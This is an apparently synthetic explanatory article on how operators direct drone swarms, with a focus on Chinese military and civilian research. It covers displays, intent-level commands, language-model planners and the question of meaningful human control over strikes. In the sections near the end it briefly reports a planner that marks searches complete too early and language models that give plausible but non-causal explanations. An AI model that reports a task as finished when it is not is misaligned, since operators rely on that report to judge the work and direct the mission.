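# Human-swarm interfaces in Chinese research: displays, intent commands, gestures and brain-computer control

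## What does it mean to direct a drone swarm?

A drone swarm is a group of uncrewed aircraft that coordinate among themselves, so one person can direct the group without piloting each aircraft. A human-swarm interface is the set of displays and input devices that person uses to observe and direct the swarm. Laboratories in China, some in the People's Liberation Army (PLA) and some in civilian universities, have built interfaces that use map displays, commands that state a goal, hand gestures, gaze, and electrical signals from the muscles and brain.

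The operator is the person who directs the swarm during a mission. The commander who orders the mission may be someone else, and may have decided much of it before the operator starts. This division of labour hardly matters unless the swarm is armed, when it becomes very important whether the operator can influence which targets the swarm attacks or only where it goes and how it behaves.

### Local rules and group behaviour

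*Human Interaction with Robot Swarms* (Kolling, Walker and colleagues, 2015), the first survey of the field, defined a swarm by how its members coordinate. Each robot follows control rules that use only its own state and its near surroundings, including its neighbours. Under the best-known flocking rules, which Craig Reynolds wrote to animate birds in computer graphics, each member keeps clear of its neighbours, matches their velocity and stays near the middle of them. The flock forms when many members follow these rules at once, although none of the rules refers to the flock itself, and researchers call such behaviour emergent. A swarm tolerates losses well because no single robot is essential, and the same approach works for ten robots or a thousand.

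Kolling and colleagues distinguish swarms from robot teams whose software has explicit goals, makes plans and assigns each robot a role. Military usage is looser and covers both. Barca (2026), in *A review of human swarm interaction*, objects to the loose usage in at least one case, a virtual-reality system in which every robot depended on a central control station. The distinction matters for target approval because a central planner can keep a list of targets for a person to approve on a screen. A swarm that runs purely on local rules has no such list unless its designers add one.

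### Why one person cannot fly every drone

Suppose twenty drones are searching a valley for a truck that carries a radar. An operator who gave each drone ten seconds of attention in turn would need 200 seconds to attend to them all, and each drone would fly unattended for 190 of those. If a drone can manage alone for only a minute before its performance drops, the operator has time to serve six others in that minute, so the ceiling is seven drones. Researchers call this ceiling fan-out. Hunt, Landowska and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload*, consider a universal figure impractical because fan-out depends so heavily on the task, the interface and the swarm's behaviour. Beyond the ceiling, according to *GURU* (2026), a paper on automating critical operations, a person who enters commands one after another cannot choose a route, resolve a collision,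 assign an objective and restore a radio link for every aircraft before the situation changes.

Kolling and colleagues describe the operator's effort in the notation that computer scientists use for algorithms. If each of *n* robots needs its own decisions, the effort grows in proportion to *n*, or O(*n*). If the operator draws a search region on a map and the robots divide it among themselves, one action serves any number of robots and the effort stays constant, or O(1). If the robots depend on one another and the operator must manage those dependencies by hand, the effort grows faster than *n*. One of their examples of O(*n*) work is authenticating weapons releases, which the operator must confirm one at a time. A good interface can therefore make twenty drones as easy to steer as one without reducing the number of strikes the operator has to approve.

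Just watching a swarm also takes effort. Hunt and colleagues showed 34 volunteers seven-second clips of 4 to 24 simulated drones in four colours. One drone vanished partway through each clip, and the volunteer had to name its colour and rate the mental workload from 1 to 7. When the number of drones changed by two or four between clips, accuracy showed no clear pattern, although people tended to report a higher workload after a small decrease than after no change. When the number changed by eight, accuracy fell after increases and rose after decreases. The volunteers were members of the public working online, and software could flag most missing drones, so the experiment measures a limit of attention and does not show how many drones a trained operator could handle.

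Trained people with better tools have done much more. In the last field exercise of OFFSET, a programme of the US defence research agency DARPA, one person directed a swarm of about 100 ground and air robots at an urban training site. Julie Adams, a researcher on the project, said through Oregon State University that the person selected a "play" and made minor adjustments to it, as a quarterback does in American football, rather than driving the vehicles. The missions succeeded, but according to *GURU*, the measured workload repeatedly exceeded the threshold for overload.

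To assess claims about "one operator", readers also need to know who else was in the field. Barca writes that another system from the same programme let one person supervise 174 vehicles. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (Taranta, Seiwert and colleagues, 2023), written by the engineers who built that system, describes a human team with five roles: a swarm commander, a swarm operator who turned the mission plan into tactics, a health engineer who monitored the network and the individual machines, a field operations officer and support staff.

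Swarms are often hard to predict, which makes limited attention more of a problem. In one model of animal groups that Kolling and colleagues discuss, each member avoids neighbours in the nearest zone, aligns with those in the next and moves towards those in the furthest. Changing the size of the zones can turn a loose cluster into a rotating ring or a column moving in parallel. People do learn to anticipate such effects. In an experiment where they chose between two behaviours for covering an area, correct choices rose from 60% to 80% over 50 trials. A swarm can also benefit from being left alone for a while, which Kolling and colleagues call neglect benevolence. Operators who sent frequent commands did worse on a search task than those who let the swarm settle first, and badly timed commands can split a flock.

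### Ways to influence a swarm

Kolling and colleagues classified methods of control by what the operator changes, and Barca uses the same scheme. The operator can select a behaviour, set parameters, alter the environment or control a leader. In military systems, the selected behaviour is often a whole task.

An operator can direct a swarm by changing the rules the drones follow or the parameters of those rules. For example, the operator can switch the drones from flocking to dispersing, so that they spread out along the valley floor, or keep them flocking but raise the preferred distance between neighbours from 50 metres to 150 to search a wider strip. Switching behaviours puts little load on the radio link. The effect of a new parameter is harder to foresee because it depends on how the drones interact, and a spacing that suits open ground may break up the flock at a narrow bend. Designers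 usually fix the parameters before a mission, and Kolling and colleagues found no detailed user studies of operators changing them during one.

An operator can direct a swarm by steering one drone as its leader. When the leader turns up a side valley, its neighbours turn after it, and then their neighbours do. This gives closer control than changing the rules the drones follow, but it requires a fast link and the operator's steady attention. In the experiments that Kolling and colleagues review, people controlled a swarm better when the other robots could recognise the leader. When sensing errors were large, however, it worked better to use leaders that the other robots could not tell apart and that only influenced the speed and heading of those around them. Barca points out that in war an enemy can target the leader.

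An operator can direct a swarm by **marking places or zones**. A virtual beacon on a farmyard draws nearby drones towards it, and a closed zone over a village keeps them out. The drones keep following their usual rules and treat the marks as features of the landscape. Some systems use virtual pheromones, marks that fade over time like the scent trails of ants, and operators have controlled up to 50,000 simulated drones with them. Beacons take some skill to use, and untrained people did better on a foraging task when they chose the swarm's behaviours directly. In another simulated system, the operator labels regions "hot" or "cold" to suggest where targets are likely to be, which weakly influences what the drones will find.

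An operator can direct a swarm by assigning it a task, such as searching the northern half of a valley and reporting every vehicle. Software then works out the routes, roles and timing. It might have twelve drones search, five relay radio signals and three watch the exits. This kind of order is an intent-level command. In the scheme of Kolling and colleagues, it comes closest to behaviour selection, where Barca also places "plays" that combine several preset behaviours. If the operator divides the swarm into groups that don't interfere with each other, the effort depends on the number of groups rather than the number of drones. A task can also include a target. "Find the radar truck and photograph it" and "find the radar truck and destroy it" have the same form, and conveying either through an interface may take the same few seconds.

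### Levels of influence

The method of control therefore does not determine how much the operator decides. For weapons, the usual distinction is between moving a system and using it against a target. Human Rights Watch (2016) explains that in debates about arms, meaningful human control refers to control over selecting and engaging targets, which specialists call a weapon's "critical functions". Dividing those functions further gives four levels of influence.

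| Level | What the operator decides | In the valley |
|---|---|---|
| Steering | Where the group goes and how it behaves | Search the northern half and avoid the village |
| Choosing a target | Which object the swarm should attack | The truck by the bridge |
| Authorising a strike | Whether a particular attack may go ahead | Attack that truck now |
| Stopping a strike | Whether to call off an attack that is imminent or under way | Break off, because a bus has pulled up beside it |

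An operator may have only some of these powers. One may pick out the truck but have to wait for a commander to authorise the strike. Another may authorise strikes on targets that software has chosen. A third may only be able to supervise and intervene while the machine acts by itself, an arrangement Chinese authors call human on the loop (人在环上).

Steering a swarm can also have lethal consequences even when the operator doesn't choose the targets. If the drones attack any vehicle that matches a stored profile, an operator who sends them into a valley has roughly determined what they will hit, without seeing or making a decision about any particular vehicle there.

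### When influence is meaningful

An operator can press a button marked "authorise" without influencing what the swarm does. This argument comes from the debate on autonomous weapons, particularly two papers written for a United Nations meeting in April 2016. Article 36, the British non-profit organisation that coined the phrase "meaningful human control over individual attacks", set out its case in *Key elements of meaningful human control* (Article 36, 2016). Its managing partner, Richard Moyes, and the political scientist Heather Roff developed the same framework in *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (Roff and Moyes, 2016), which treats control more broadly, from the design of a weapon to the investigation after its use.

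Both papers start from the premises that most people find it unacceptable for a machine to apply force without any human control, and that a person who presses a "fire" button because a computer indicates they should, without clarity or awareness about what is happening, does not exercise substantive control. They derive four elements of human control from these premises: predictable, reliable and transparent technology; accurate information for the user; timely judgement and action, with the possibility of timely intervention; and accountability. Accountability depends mostly on law and military organisation. For an operator at a console, the other three elements amount to having information, a real choice and time.

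*Information* covers more than the target's position. Article 36 asks that the people who decide on an attack understand what result they want, what kinds of object the weapon will treat as targets, how it will apply force, and who or what else is in the area. An icon on a map labelled "truck, 92%" gives the operator little of this information. The operator would need to know what the percentage measures, what the sensor saw and whether there are people near the bridge.

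*A real choice* means that the operator can refuse, and that refusing changes what happens. Neither paper lists choice as a separate element, but the objection to the "fire" button makes little sense without it. Choice also has a basis in existing law. Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires those who plan or decide upon an attack to refrain from it or cancel it in certain circumstances, and the advocacy group Article 36 reads these rules as addressed to people, since machines do not apply law. Roff and Moyes warn that over-confidence in a system can bias judgement, so an operator who is able to refuse but approves every suggestion may be adding very little.

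The *time* available has to be long enough for a person to judge and act, but short enough for the information to remain true. Suppose all twenty drones report a possible target within the same minute, and the operator needs 30 seconds for each. The last report waits nearly ten minutes, and by then the target may have moved. Roff and Moyes allow "timely" to mean anything from picoseconds to days, and they accept that another machine may carry out the intervention. That is reasonable for a safety mechanism, but it doesn't give the operator any influence, because a person needs enough time to act.

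Swarms make it especially hard to say what counts as one "attack". The organisation Article 36 accepts that one attack may involve several strikes on several objects, but insists on limits in space and time, because a machine should not go from one attack to the next without a fresh human judgement. If an operator approves "all radar vehicles in the valley, for the next three hours", it is unclear whether that person has authorised one attack or a series of unknown ones. Article 36 worries that autonomy will stretch the concept until a single approval covers what would once have required many. It argues that, in environments of equal complexity, a larger area and a longer period of independent operation make outcomes less predictable and so reduce control. By that reasoning, the three-hour order gives the operator less control than a decision about a particular truck would.

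Critics complain that "meaningful" is vague. Article 36 fairly replies that "appropriate" or "effective" would be just as vague until governments spell out the elements, but it concedes that its own elements do not say how much of each is enough. Control also need not rest with the operator. Roff and Moyes spread it over design, training, use and accountability afterwards. An operator with very little influence may be carrying out the orders of a commander who examined every target before launch. The three conditions cover only what an operator can do through an interface, so a low score does not prove that nobody was in control.

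The conditions are not binding law either. A December 2025 draft from a UN expert group on these weapons refers to "context-appropriate human judgement and control" (CCW GGE LAWS, 2025). The International Committee of the Red Cross welcomed more detailed provisions in a later version, singling out practical measures for human control and requirements that the weapons be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable (ICRC, 2026). A Reuters report that ThePrint carried in March 2026 described specific binding standards as virtually non-existent. Stanciuc (2026), in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’*, reports that the November talks ended without a mandate to negotiate a treaty and will continue until 2028.

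### Chinese research and the evidence for it

Much of the published Chinese work on directing swarms comes from the National University of Defense Technology (NUDT) in Changsha, which belongs to the PLA. Its researchers have for some time treated human control of swarms as a distinct technical field. *Miniature fixed-wing UAV swarms* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2020), a Chinese-language survey led from NUDT, lists swarm command and control as one of seven core technologies, alongside system architecture, communications, planning, airframes, collective flight and safety. Its bibliography includes a 2009 Chinese article on how people might supervise several drones at once. Swarm research also takes place at other PLA academies, such as the Air Force Engineering University, at civilian universities, including Beihang University in Beijing and the University of Science and Technology of China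 in Hefei, and at state-owned defence companies such as China Electronics Technology Group Corporation. Research at a civilian institution may still have a military purpose, and the armed forces have not necessarily adopted what military institutions invent.

Research papers are the best evidence of how an interface works because they describe the equipment, the commands, the number of participants and the error rates, and other researchers can check the reasoning. They show much less about real operations. Şiean, Grădinaru and colleagues (2023), in *Opportunities and Challenges in Human-Swarm Interaction*, searched two large databases of engineering papers, from any country, and found nine that met their criteria. The median swarm had three drones. The search was narrow and the field has grown since, but Barca still found in 2026 that researchers test most systems in simulation or with a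 small number of robots. Most of the techniques also assume that the person is near the robots, whereas a military operator is likely to be far away and may face radio jamming. A paper on an unarmed laboratory swarm can show that a person is able to select one object rather than another, but not who would have the authority to attack it.

State television shows large swarms and the soldiers who operate them, which papers seldom do. A broadcast like the 200-drone demonstration is reasonable evidence that the aircraft exist and that the authorities want an audience to see them, but it is weak evidence about the operator. Editors choose the shots, the narrator may describe a hoped-for function as a working one, and viewers don't learn how many attempts failed or how much of the flight was programmed beforehand. Since the American trials had five roles, it is also reasonable to ask who else was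 working off camera.

Readers who don't know Chinese depend largely on foreign analysts who collect and translate articles and textbooks to learn what Chinese military authors think about authority over strikes. From these translations, readers can establish that an author argued for a certain division of work between people and machines, and when. An article in a military journal may express official policy, a faction's preference or one officer's opinion, and outsiders often find it hard to tell which. Analysts are also more likely to translate striking passages than routine ones. Small differences in wording can matter too, such as whether a phrase means that a person *can* intervene or *must* approve. Even a faithful translation of a clear rule would not show whether a fielded interface gives the operator the information and the time to follow it.

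## What does the operator see?

An operator gets most of their information about a swarm from a ground control station, the screens, computers and radios used to follow drones and send them commands. A station for a single aircraft usually shows its height, speed, heading and battery level beside its camera feed. Repeating that layout for every drone in a swarm would soon fill any screen, so designers have to choose what to leave out.

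### Ground stations for swarms

Drawing on their own field trials, Wang and colleagues argue in their 2020 NUDT survey that ordinary station software, which supervises aircraft at the level of flight control, would overwhelm the operator of a large swarm. They recommend that software analyse status reports and sensor data before displaying them and highlight the results of interest. The operator should be able to open and close panels, and the main panel should hold commands for the group, such as searching for targets or forming up. Four of the five authors had already helped to build a working station, which Liu, Wang and colleagues (2019) describe in *Mission Oriented Miniature Fixed-wing UAV Swarms* along with the 21 drones it controlled.

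The team built this station in several forms. The vehicle-mounted version shows the drones' status, what their sensors have detected, the terrain, and diagnostic information such as the state of the radio links and the wind. A portable version with several screens is for mountain and lake areas that are hard to reach by car. A tablet version is for drone pilots and for "high authorities" who want to monitor the swarm, so a superior might watch a mission without running it.

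The radio links also limit what the operator sees. Long-range radios can reach more than ten kilometres but carry only about 100 kilobits per second. Liu and colleagues therefore reserve them for commands, positions and coordination, and send images and video over a separate channel that tolerates delay. A drone's position on the map can be up to date while its camera picture is several seconds old. The field experiments tested the architecture with formation flight and target tracking, and offer little evidence about how well a person understood the screen.

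A more recent design has the same gap. For *Prototyping of UAV swarm control software*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2024) interviewed experts and drew rough mock-ups of screens for large swarms with several types of drone. The corresponding author is at Zhejiang University. The team then used heuristic evaluation, in which assessors compare a design with a list of usability principles, and reported overall satisfaction of 89%. The assessors found that alerts were too easy to miss, that operators could not adjust the amount of information, and that the software did little to prevent mistaken commands. These findings are useful to have before anyone writes the software, but the 89% measures opinions of a mock-up, so it doesn't show whether an operator would notice an alert during a mission.

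### Forty-eight drones on one screen

Suppose that 48 drones, in six groups of eight, are searching the valley for the radar truck. *Intelligent Optimization Method of Human–Computer Interaction Interface for UAV Cluster Attack Mission* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2023) describes an interface designed for attack missions. It shows four drones at a time, with nine items for each, including height, flight mode, battery voltage and radio link. For 48 drones, the same panel would need 12 successive pages to show 432 values, more than anyone could keep track of.

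A summary screen could replace those pages with a map and six outlines, one around each group's area. Beside each outline, the station might show how many drones are still flying, their task, how much of their area they have searched, and their most urgent alert, for a total of 24 items. If one group has searched 20% of its area while the others have reached 60%, the operator can see the problem and send help. *UAVs Meet LLMs*, a 2025 review of drones and language models, describes a similar approach, in which the operator receives combined data from the whole swarm and the software flags anomalies.

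The summary works by leaving out detail, but sometimes the operator needs that detail. If seven drones in a group have 80% of their battery left and the eighth has 10%, the average is 71%, which looks safe. Showing the lowest value instead would reveal the weak battery, but the designers have to anticipate the problem. An outline can also mislead, because if the software draws it around the main cluster, a drone that has strayed over the village may disappear from view.

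A single target is even harder to represent. Drone 31 reports a vehicle, and a red diamond appears on the map with the label "radar truck, 92%". The 24 group items don't help the operator decide whether the label is right. For that, they need a picture large enough to distinguish a radar from, say, a folded crane, and a wider view that shows who is nearby. A second drone's view from another angle and a record of where the vehicle came from would also help, but nobody is watching the other 47 drones while the operator examines all this.

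Showing every drone's camera on the screen at once would make each picture too small for the operator to identify a vehicle. On an ordinary high-definition monitor, 48 video windows in a grid would each be 240 pixels wide. If a camera covers a strip of ground 400 metres across, an eight-metre truck spans about five pixels. A workable display has to let the operator move between the summary and one drone's evidence, which adds to the time needed to judge a target.

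### Experiments with operators

In *Operator Distraction Detection for UAV Ground Monitoring Missions*, Xu, Sun and colleagues (2025) at Nanjing University of Aeronautics and Astronautics tested people on a display that moves from summary to detail. Eight simulated drones, shown as red icons, searched a map on their own. When one detected a suspicious object, its icon turned yellow. The participant pressed a key to connect to that drone, inspected an aerial photograph and judged whether the detection was correct. The 22 participants, aged 20 to 25, each handled nine such events in about half an hour. The researchers excluded one person who kept looking away from the screen.

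After each event, the software asked whether the participant had been distracted just before it. Participants said yes in 71 of 189 cases (38%), even though the researchers had asked them to concentrate and respond as fast as possible. Distraction correlated with slower reactions (0.89, where 1 is a perfect correlation). The accuracy result is harder to interpret. The paper concludes that distraction harms performance, but the correlation between distraction and accuracy is also positive, which fits that conclusion only if higher values mean more mistakes. The paper gives no average reaction times or error rates.

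Xu and colleagues also tried to detect distraction from eye movements, without first calibrating the eye tracker for each person. Their best classifiers averaged 82% accuracy on people they had not been trained on, compared with 62% for guessing "attentive" every time. A station could use such a detector to prompt an operator whose attention has drifted. But the alerts never overlapped and came at least a minute apart, so the experiment shows how people cope with boredom, not what they would do if five icons turned yellow together.

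Other Chinese researchers have studied overload, mostly for crews who work alongside drones. *A study on design and multimodal evaluation of intuitive interfaces* (2026), by Qu, Chen and colleagues at the PLA's Air Force Engineering University, compares a traditional display with one that relies more on icons, colour and highlighting. They report that participants using the new display in a simulated battlefield task had better awareness of the situation and worked more efficiently. Participants also rated their workload lower with the new display on NASA-TLX, a standard questionnaire (p = 0.003). Chance alone would rarely produce such a difference, but the p-value doesn't measure its size. Qu and colleagues suggest putting no more than three visual cues on a single symbol. Three cues might be enough to convey a vehicle's type, movement and threat level, but would leave little room for the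 evidence behind the label.

Hiding detail can also reduce the operator's workload. Wu, Wu and colleagues (2025) deliberately overloaded people in a simulation of a pilot commanding several drones, then blurred the background of the situation map and adjusted its contrast. Medium contrast worked best throughout, combined with low or moderate blur at lower workloads and moderate or heavy blur at higher ones. This may well help a pilot keep track of drones, but it could be a poor choice for judging a strike, because the blur could hide details such as a school beside a target truck.

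Virtual reality can give the operator a sense of the group as a whole. The Chinese study *Human-Swarm Robots Interaction Approach Based on Virtual Reality and Eye Tracking* reproduces a robot swarm in a virtual scene and uses the operator's gaze to steer it. In trials, real robots roamed, tracked a target and followed a path. These trials show that an operator can use the display to move the group, but not that the operator can understand what each robot has found.

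The best comparison study of what people understand as the number of drones grows comes from Singapore and France. In *FleetScape*, Xu, Garcia and colleagues (2026) built a mixed-reality "sandtable", a miniature three-dimensional city that the operator sees through a headset. It shows the selected drone in detail and the others as simple rings and markers. Six experienced pilots used it to supervise simulated building inspections with 5, 10 and 15 drones. The researchers paused each seven-minute session three times, hid the display and asked the pilots what was happening and what would happen next.

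| Average result | 5 drones | 10 drones | 15 drones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Awareness of drone status (0 to 1) | 0.86 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Awareness of mission progress (0 to 1) | 0.76 | 0.71 | 0.70 |
| Workload (1 to 10) | 4.17 | 5.83 | 6.33 |
| Inspection points covered per drone | 39.6 | 38.2 | 32.1 |

The pilots' grasp of the mission declined only slightly, but their knowledge of the drones fell sharply when the fleet grew from 5 to 10 drones. Larger fleets still inspected more points in total, so an organisation that measured only output would conclude that 15 drones were better, even though the pilot understood less about them. Several pilots responded by leaving the drones alone until an alert sounded. One said that five would be comfortable in the real world and that 15 belonged in a simulator. The exact figures are uncertain because there were only six pilots and their scores varied widely.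 Inspecting buildings is also much simpler than finding targets that may hide or move.

None of these experiments measured whether an operator could tell a lawful target from an unlawful one. Jia and colleagues note in *Understanding Situation Awareness in Multi-UAV Supervision* that most earlier research has concentrated on monitoring the system, for example by tracking the drones' positions. An operator could do very well on a test of system monitoring and still know almost nothing about the target.

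### An interface for attack missions

The interface by Chen and colleagues relates more directly to the operator's decisions. It has four areas: a map of the drones and enemy ground targets, a panel showing the drones' condition, another showing each target's type, coordinates and threat level, and a planning area where the operator assigns tasks and authorises attacks. In the simulated mission, the operator first chooses a route around a known threat. A reconnaissance drone then searches for ground targets on its own, and the operator selects one for the formation to attack while keeping the drones out of a threat area that appears unexpectedly.

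When the formation enters the attack zone, it sends the operator a request, and the operator has three seconds to order the attack. If no order comes, perhaps because the operator is distracted, the drones return without attacking. The operator chooses the target and authorises the strike. Three seconds is enough time to confirm an earlier decision, but hardly enough to open a picture and reconsider it.

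An algorithm rearranges the areas of the display as the mission proceeds. One of the factors it uses is a value for each area that changes with the stage of the mission. Target information has a value of 5 while the operator is choosing a target and 1 when the attack request arrives. The value of the planning area, which contains the authorisation control, rises from 3 to 5. The designers seem to have assumed that the operator has identified the target before the final stage. That may be reasonable for a bunker, but a truck can drive away or a bus can stop next to it.

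Chen and colleagues compared this adaptive display with a fixed one and report that "operator divergence", a measure they derived from eye movements, was 11.59% lower with the adaptive display. The adaptive display's "fitness" was more than 2.5 times as high, but a large gain is unsurprising because fitness is the score the algorithm is designed to maximise. The comparison also favoured the adaptive display because the fixed one kept the first-stage layout throughout the mission. Neither measure shows whether people chose the right target or would have withheld an attack when the situation changed.

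### What the operator needs to judge an attack

A target's type, coordinates and threat level are inferred, so the operator needs to know the source of the identification to judge them. The source might be a daylight camera, an infrared sensor, a radio signal or a list that a commander loaded before launch, and each is prone to different errors. In the NUDT system, software on the drone recognises an object in the camera image, then estimates its location from its place in the picture, the drone's position and attitude, and the camera angle. At a distance of 500 metres, a two-degree error in that angle shifts the estimate by at least 17 metres, which could move the marker from the truck to the bus. Liu and colleagues suggest combining estimates from several drones to locate targets more accurately. Agreement between drones is weaker evidence of what the object is, because drones running the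 same recognition software may all make the same mistake.

The display also has to make clear what its confidence figure means. Suppose the software correctly flags 90% of radar trucks and wrongly flags 5% of ordinary ones. If the valley contains two radar trucks and 98 ordinary ones, the swarm will flag on average 1.8 radar trucks and 4.9 ordinary trucks. Only about 27% of the alerts would be correct, even though someone could truthfully call the software "90% accurate". An operator who sees "92%" needs to know whether it is the estimated chance that this vehicle is a radar truck or only a score from the recognition software. Showing the next most likely identification would also help.

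The display should show how old each picture is. If jamming forced the swarm to send images over the slow radio channel, a 200-kilobyte photograph would take 16 seconds to arrive, even with no other traffic. A truck moving at 36 kilometres an hour would travel 160 metres in that time. The map should also distinguish between where a drone last saw the vehicle and where software predicts it is now, because an operator could easily mistake a smoothly moving icon for a live observation.

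The operator also needs to see how much time is left to decide on an attack and, after approving it, to call it off. The fixed-wing drones in the NUDT trials cruised at 19 metres a second, at which speed a drone would cover 57 metres during a three-second request. If several requests are waiting, each needs its own countdown. The screen must also show what the drones will do when a countdown reaches zero, because an operator who is still unsure can safely keep looking if they will turn back but has to act at once if they will attack.

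## How much can be said in one command?

Intent-level commands are useful to an operator who has no time to watch every drone or plan its flight. With a suitable interface, a six-word command such as "Search this area and report vehicles" can send out twenty drones. The software plans the flights, but it may also make decisions that the operator would have preferred to make.

Ji, Hu and colleagues (2025) point out in *An LLM-based Framework for Human-Swarm Teaming Cognition in Disaster Search and Rescue* that earlier voice interfaces matched speech to a small set of fixed commands, such as "take off" or "scan area". Many newer interfaces use a large language model, a program trained on huge amounts of text that can turn an ordinary sentence into a plan or computer code. Fixed commands restrict what the operator can ask for, but they also reduce the risk of the software badly misinterpreting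 a request.

### From one sentence to many flights

Ji and colleagues at Northwestern Polytechnical University in Xi'an built a system that handles every step from spoken command to drone flight. They designed it for disaster rescue and tested it with three simulated drones, but the same steps would apply to the valley.

The operator marks an area on the map and speaks the order. One program transcribes the speech and another identifies objects in the drones' pictures. The language model combines these results with the earlier conversation and the drones' current state, then fills in a form with fields for task type, target, priority, constraints and location. An order to search for vehicles in the marked area supplies the task type, target and location, but the software has to infer the priority and constraints or leave those fields empty.

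The model next divides the task repeatedly until a single drone can carry out each part. It consults a library of the drones' performance limits, standard search tactics and the instructions the drones accept. It might choose a zigzag for a wide search and a tight circle for a damaged building. In the valley it might give each searching drone its own strip of ground. It then puts the tasks in order and writes the code to fly the drones.

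Before takeoff, the operator sees a plain-language summary of the plan and can also open the model's reasoning and the code. If the operator rejects the plan and says "avoid the northwest quadrant", the model plans again with that constraint. Requiring approval is a design decision, however, and the same software can launch its first plan without it.

By the end of the valley search, the software will have made at least seven choices for the operator:

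| Step | What the software chooses | A reasonable choice the operator may not want |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the order | What counts as a vehicle | It ignores trucks parked under netting |
| Setting the task | How thoroughly to search | It checks only the roads and farmyards |
| Dividing the work | Which drones go where, and in what order | It starts with the nearest ground and reaches the bridge last |
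| Planning the flights | Routes, heights and acceptable risk | It flies low over the village for better pictures |
| Reporting | How sure it must be before it reports | It holds back doubtful sightings |
| Changing the plan | What to do when something goes wrong | It gives up on a side valley after losing two drones |
| Finishing | When the search is complete | It stops after one pass, although mist hid part of the ground |

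An operator could settle all of these in advance by saying, "Search every part of this area, including under trees, start at the bridge, stay above 100 metres near the village, report anything that might be a vehicle, and repeat any strip you could not see." A language model can accept an order that long, but the operator has to think of every point beforehand, which is much of the planning.

### Does approving the plan help?

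Ji and colleagues tested the value of approval directly. Ten operators, from novices to experts, each tried four methods in ten randomly generated disaster scenes, for 400 trials in total. Of the three drones, one mapped obstacles, one looked for survivors' body heat and one maintained the radio link. A collision, a lost link or a flight into a dangerous wind zone counted as failure.

| Method | Missions that succeeded | Average mission time |
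|---|---|---|
| The operator writes the code by hand | 87% | 1,295 seconds |
| A language model plans without the library or worked examples | 11% | 393 seconds |
| The full planner launches its first plan without approval | 62% | 387 seconds |
| The full planner waits for the operator to confirm or correct the plan | 94% | 463 seconds |

Operator approval added 76 seconds and raised the success rate from 62% to 94%. This is good evidence that operators helped, but it is less clear how. Half of the failures without approval (19 of 38) happened when drones flew into wind zones that had appeared after the mission began. An operator who warns the planner about new weather is supplying information rather than spotting a mistake in the plan. The other failures came from badly placed relays and poor routes, which a careful reader might have caught. The planner fixed 97% of the problems that operators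 flagged, but the paper doesn't count the problems they missed.

The comparison with hand-written code may also overstate the system's advantage, since few operators would direct drones by writing and debugging Python. The effect on workload is uncertain because the paper's results table gives a score of 28.3 out of 100 with approval and 42.8 without, while its text describes the score as rising from 28.3 to 42.8 when approval is added. A plan for three drones is also much easier to read than one for twenty.

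### The "group chat" framework

Two years earlier, Li Xuelong's team at the same university had presented a looser arrangement, in which a person and several drones exchange messages in one conversation. Zhao and Qin (2023) describe it in the China Daily article *Research allows UAV swarms to 'talk' in 'group chat'*. The person posts an instruction, and the drones take on parts of it according to their abilities. The drones also post what they see and hear in ordinary language, and large language models turn the conversation into instructions for them.

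In the team's experiment, the person asked five drones to find a key in a field. The drones divided the ground among themselves and photographed suspicious objects. One posted a picture of a key, and the person confirmed that it was the right one. The drones then discussed what to do and sent one with a retractable claw to pick it up. Confirming the key was the only decision the person made after the initial order. A photograph was enough for that decision because a key looks much the same from any angle and a mistake would have done no harm.

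Zhang reports in *Chinese team creates drones with ‘human brains’ able to tackle complex tasks* that the researchers also claim the conversation makes the machines' thinking transparent to people. An operator can read the messages, but a language model can write a plausible reason for an action without that reason having caused it. Volume may also be a problem, since twenty drones each posting a message every ten seconds would send the operator 120 a minute.

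The public evidence was a demonstration without experimental results. The university's announcement included a video, according to Bangkok Post's *Chinese team creates drones with human brains able to tackle complex tasks*. The account by Zhao and Qin gives no success rate, number of attempts or comparison with another method. It also doesn't cover whether someone reading the chat could predict what the drones would do next, which would be the obvious test of transparency. Zhao Bin, a member of the team, expected a typical application in about two years.

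Li and Zhao later helped to write *COHERENT* (Liu, Tang and colleagues, 2024), which did measure robots' conversations. A central language model gave out one subtask at a time to flying robots, robot dogs and robotic arms, and revised its plan after each robot reported back. This approach completed 97.5% of 40 simulated household tasks. When the robots instead discussed each step among themselves, they completed 60%, and a second round of discussion reduced that to 37.5%. The robots often misjudged what the others could do. Some planned as though an action that another robot had merely suggested had already happened, and some discussions kept returning to the same points. The team adapted the conversational method from another group's design, so the result doesn't directly test the 2023 system, but it does suggest that robots can discuss a task fluently and still coordinate badly.

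A central planner is also easier to supervise because there is only one plan to check, but that plan keeps changing. In a real-world trial of the system, a user told a team that included three quadrotors, "Go to the kitchen and get something to eat." The kitchen door turned out to be shut, so the planner sent a robot dog to open it, and the quadrotors returned with cookies. Nobody would object to that change, but a person who had approved an initial plan for the valley would not have approved its fifth revision unless the software requested approval again or the person had set limits on what it could change.

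### Chinese language-model research since 2025

The most detailed Chinese test of natural-language orders is NUDT's *MultiUAV-Plat* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026). It has 1,500 tasks for groups of 3 to 30 simulated drones, including searching areas, patrolling and visiting targets. The software had no access to the whole map and detected targets and obstacles only when a drone came near them. Each task had between 1 and 39 conditions, all of which the software had to meet to pass.

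The best combination, the language model DeepSeek-V4-Pro in the team's own planning framework, passed 70.3% of the tasks. On average it met 84.9% of a task's conditions, so many of the failed missions were nearly complete. A search of the valley that missed one strip would fail in this way, and the operator might not notice. The software did better in area-search scenarios (79.8%) than in those where it had to allocate many targets among the drones (56.0%). When a drone had to photograph a particular target, the target appeared in the photograph only about half the time.

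A false report of success is worse for an operator than a reported failure, because nobody sends another drone to an area that the screen shows as searched. The NUDT framework outperformed a simpler method overall but did slightly worse at searching areas completely, meeting 80.1% of those conditions compared with 85.4%. Zhang and colleagues suspect that it sometimes marks a task as finished too early. The software got these results with help it wouldn't have in the field, since it could check with the test platform whether it had passed and try again if it had not. The study involved no operators, so it measures how well software carries out written orders, not how well people can express what they want.

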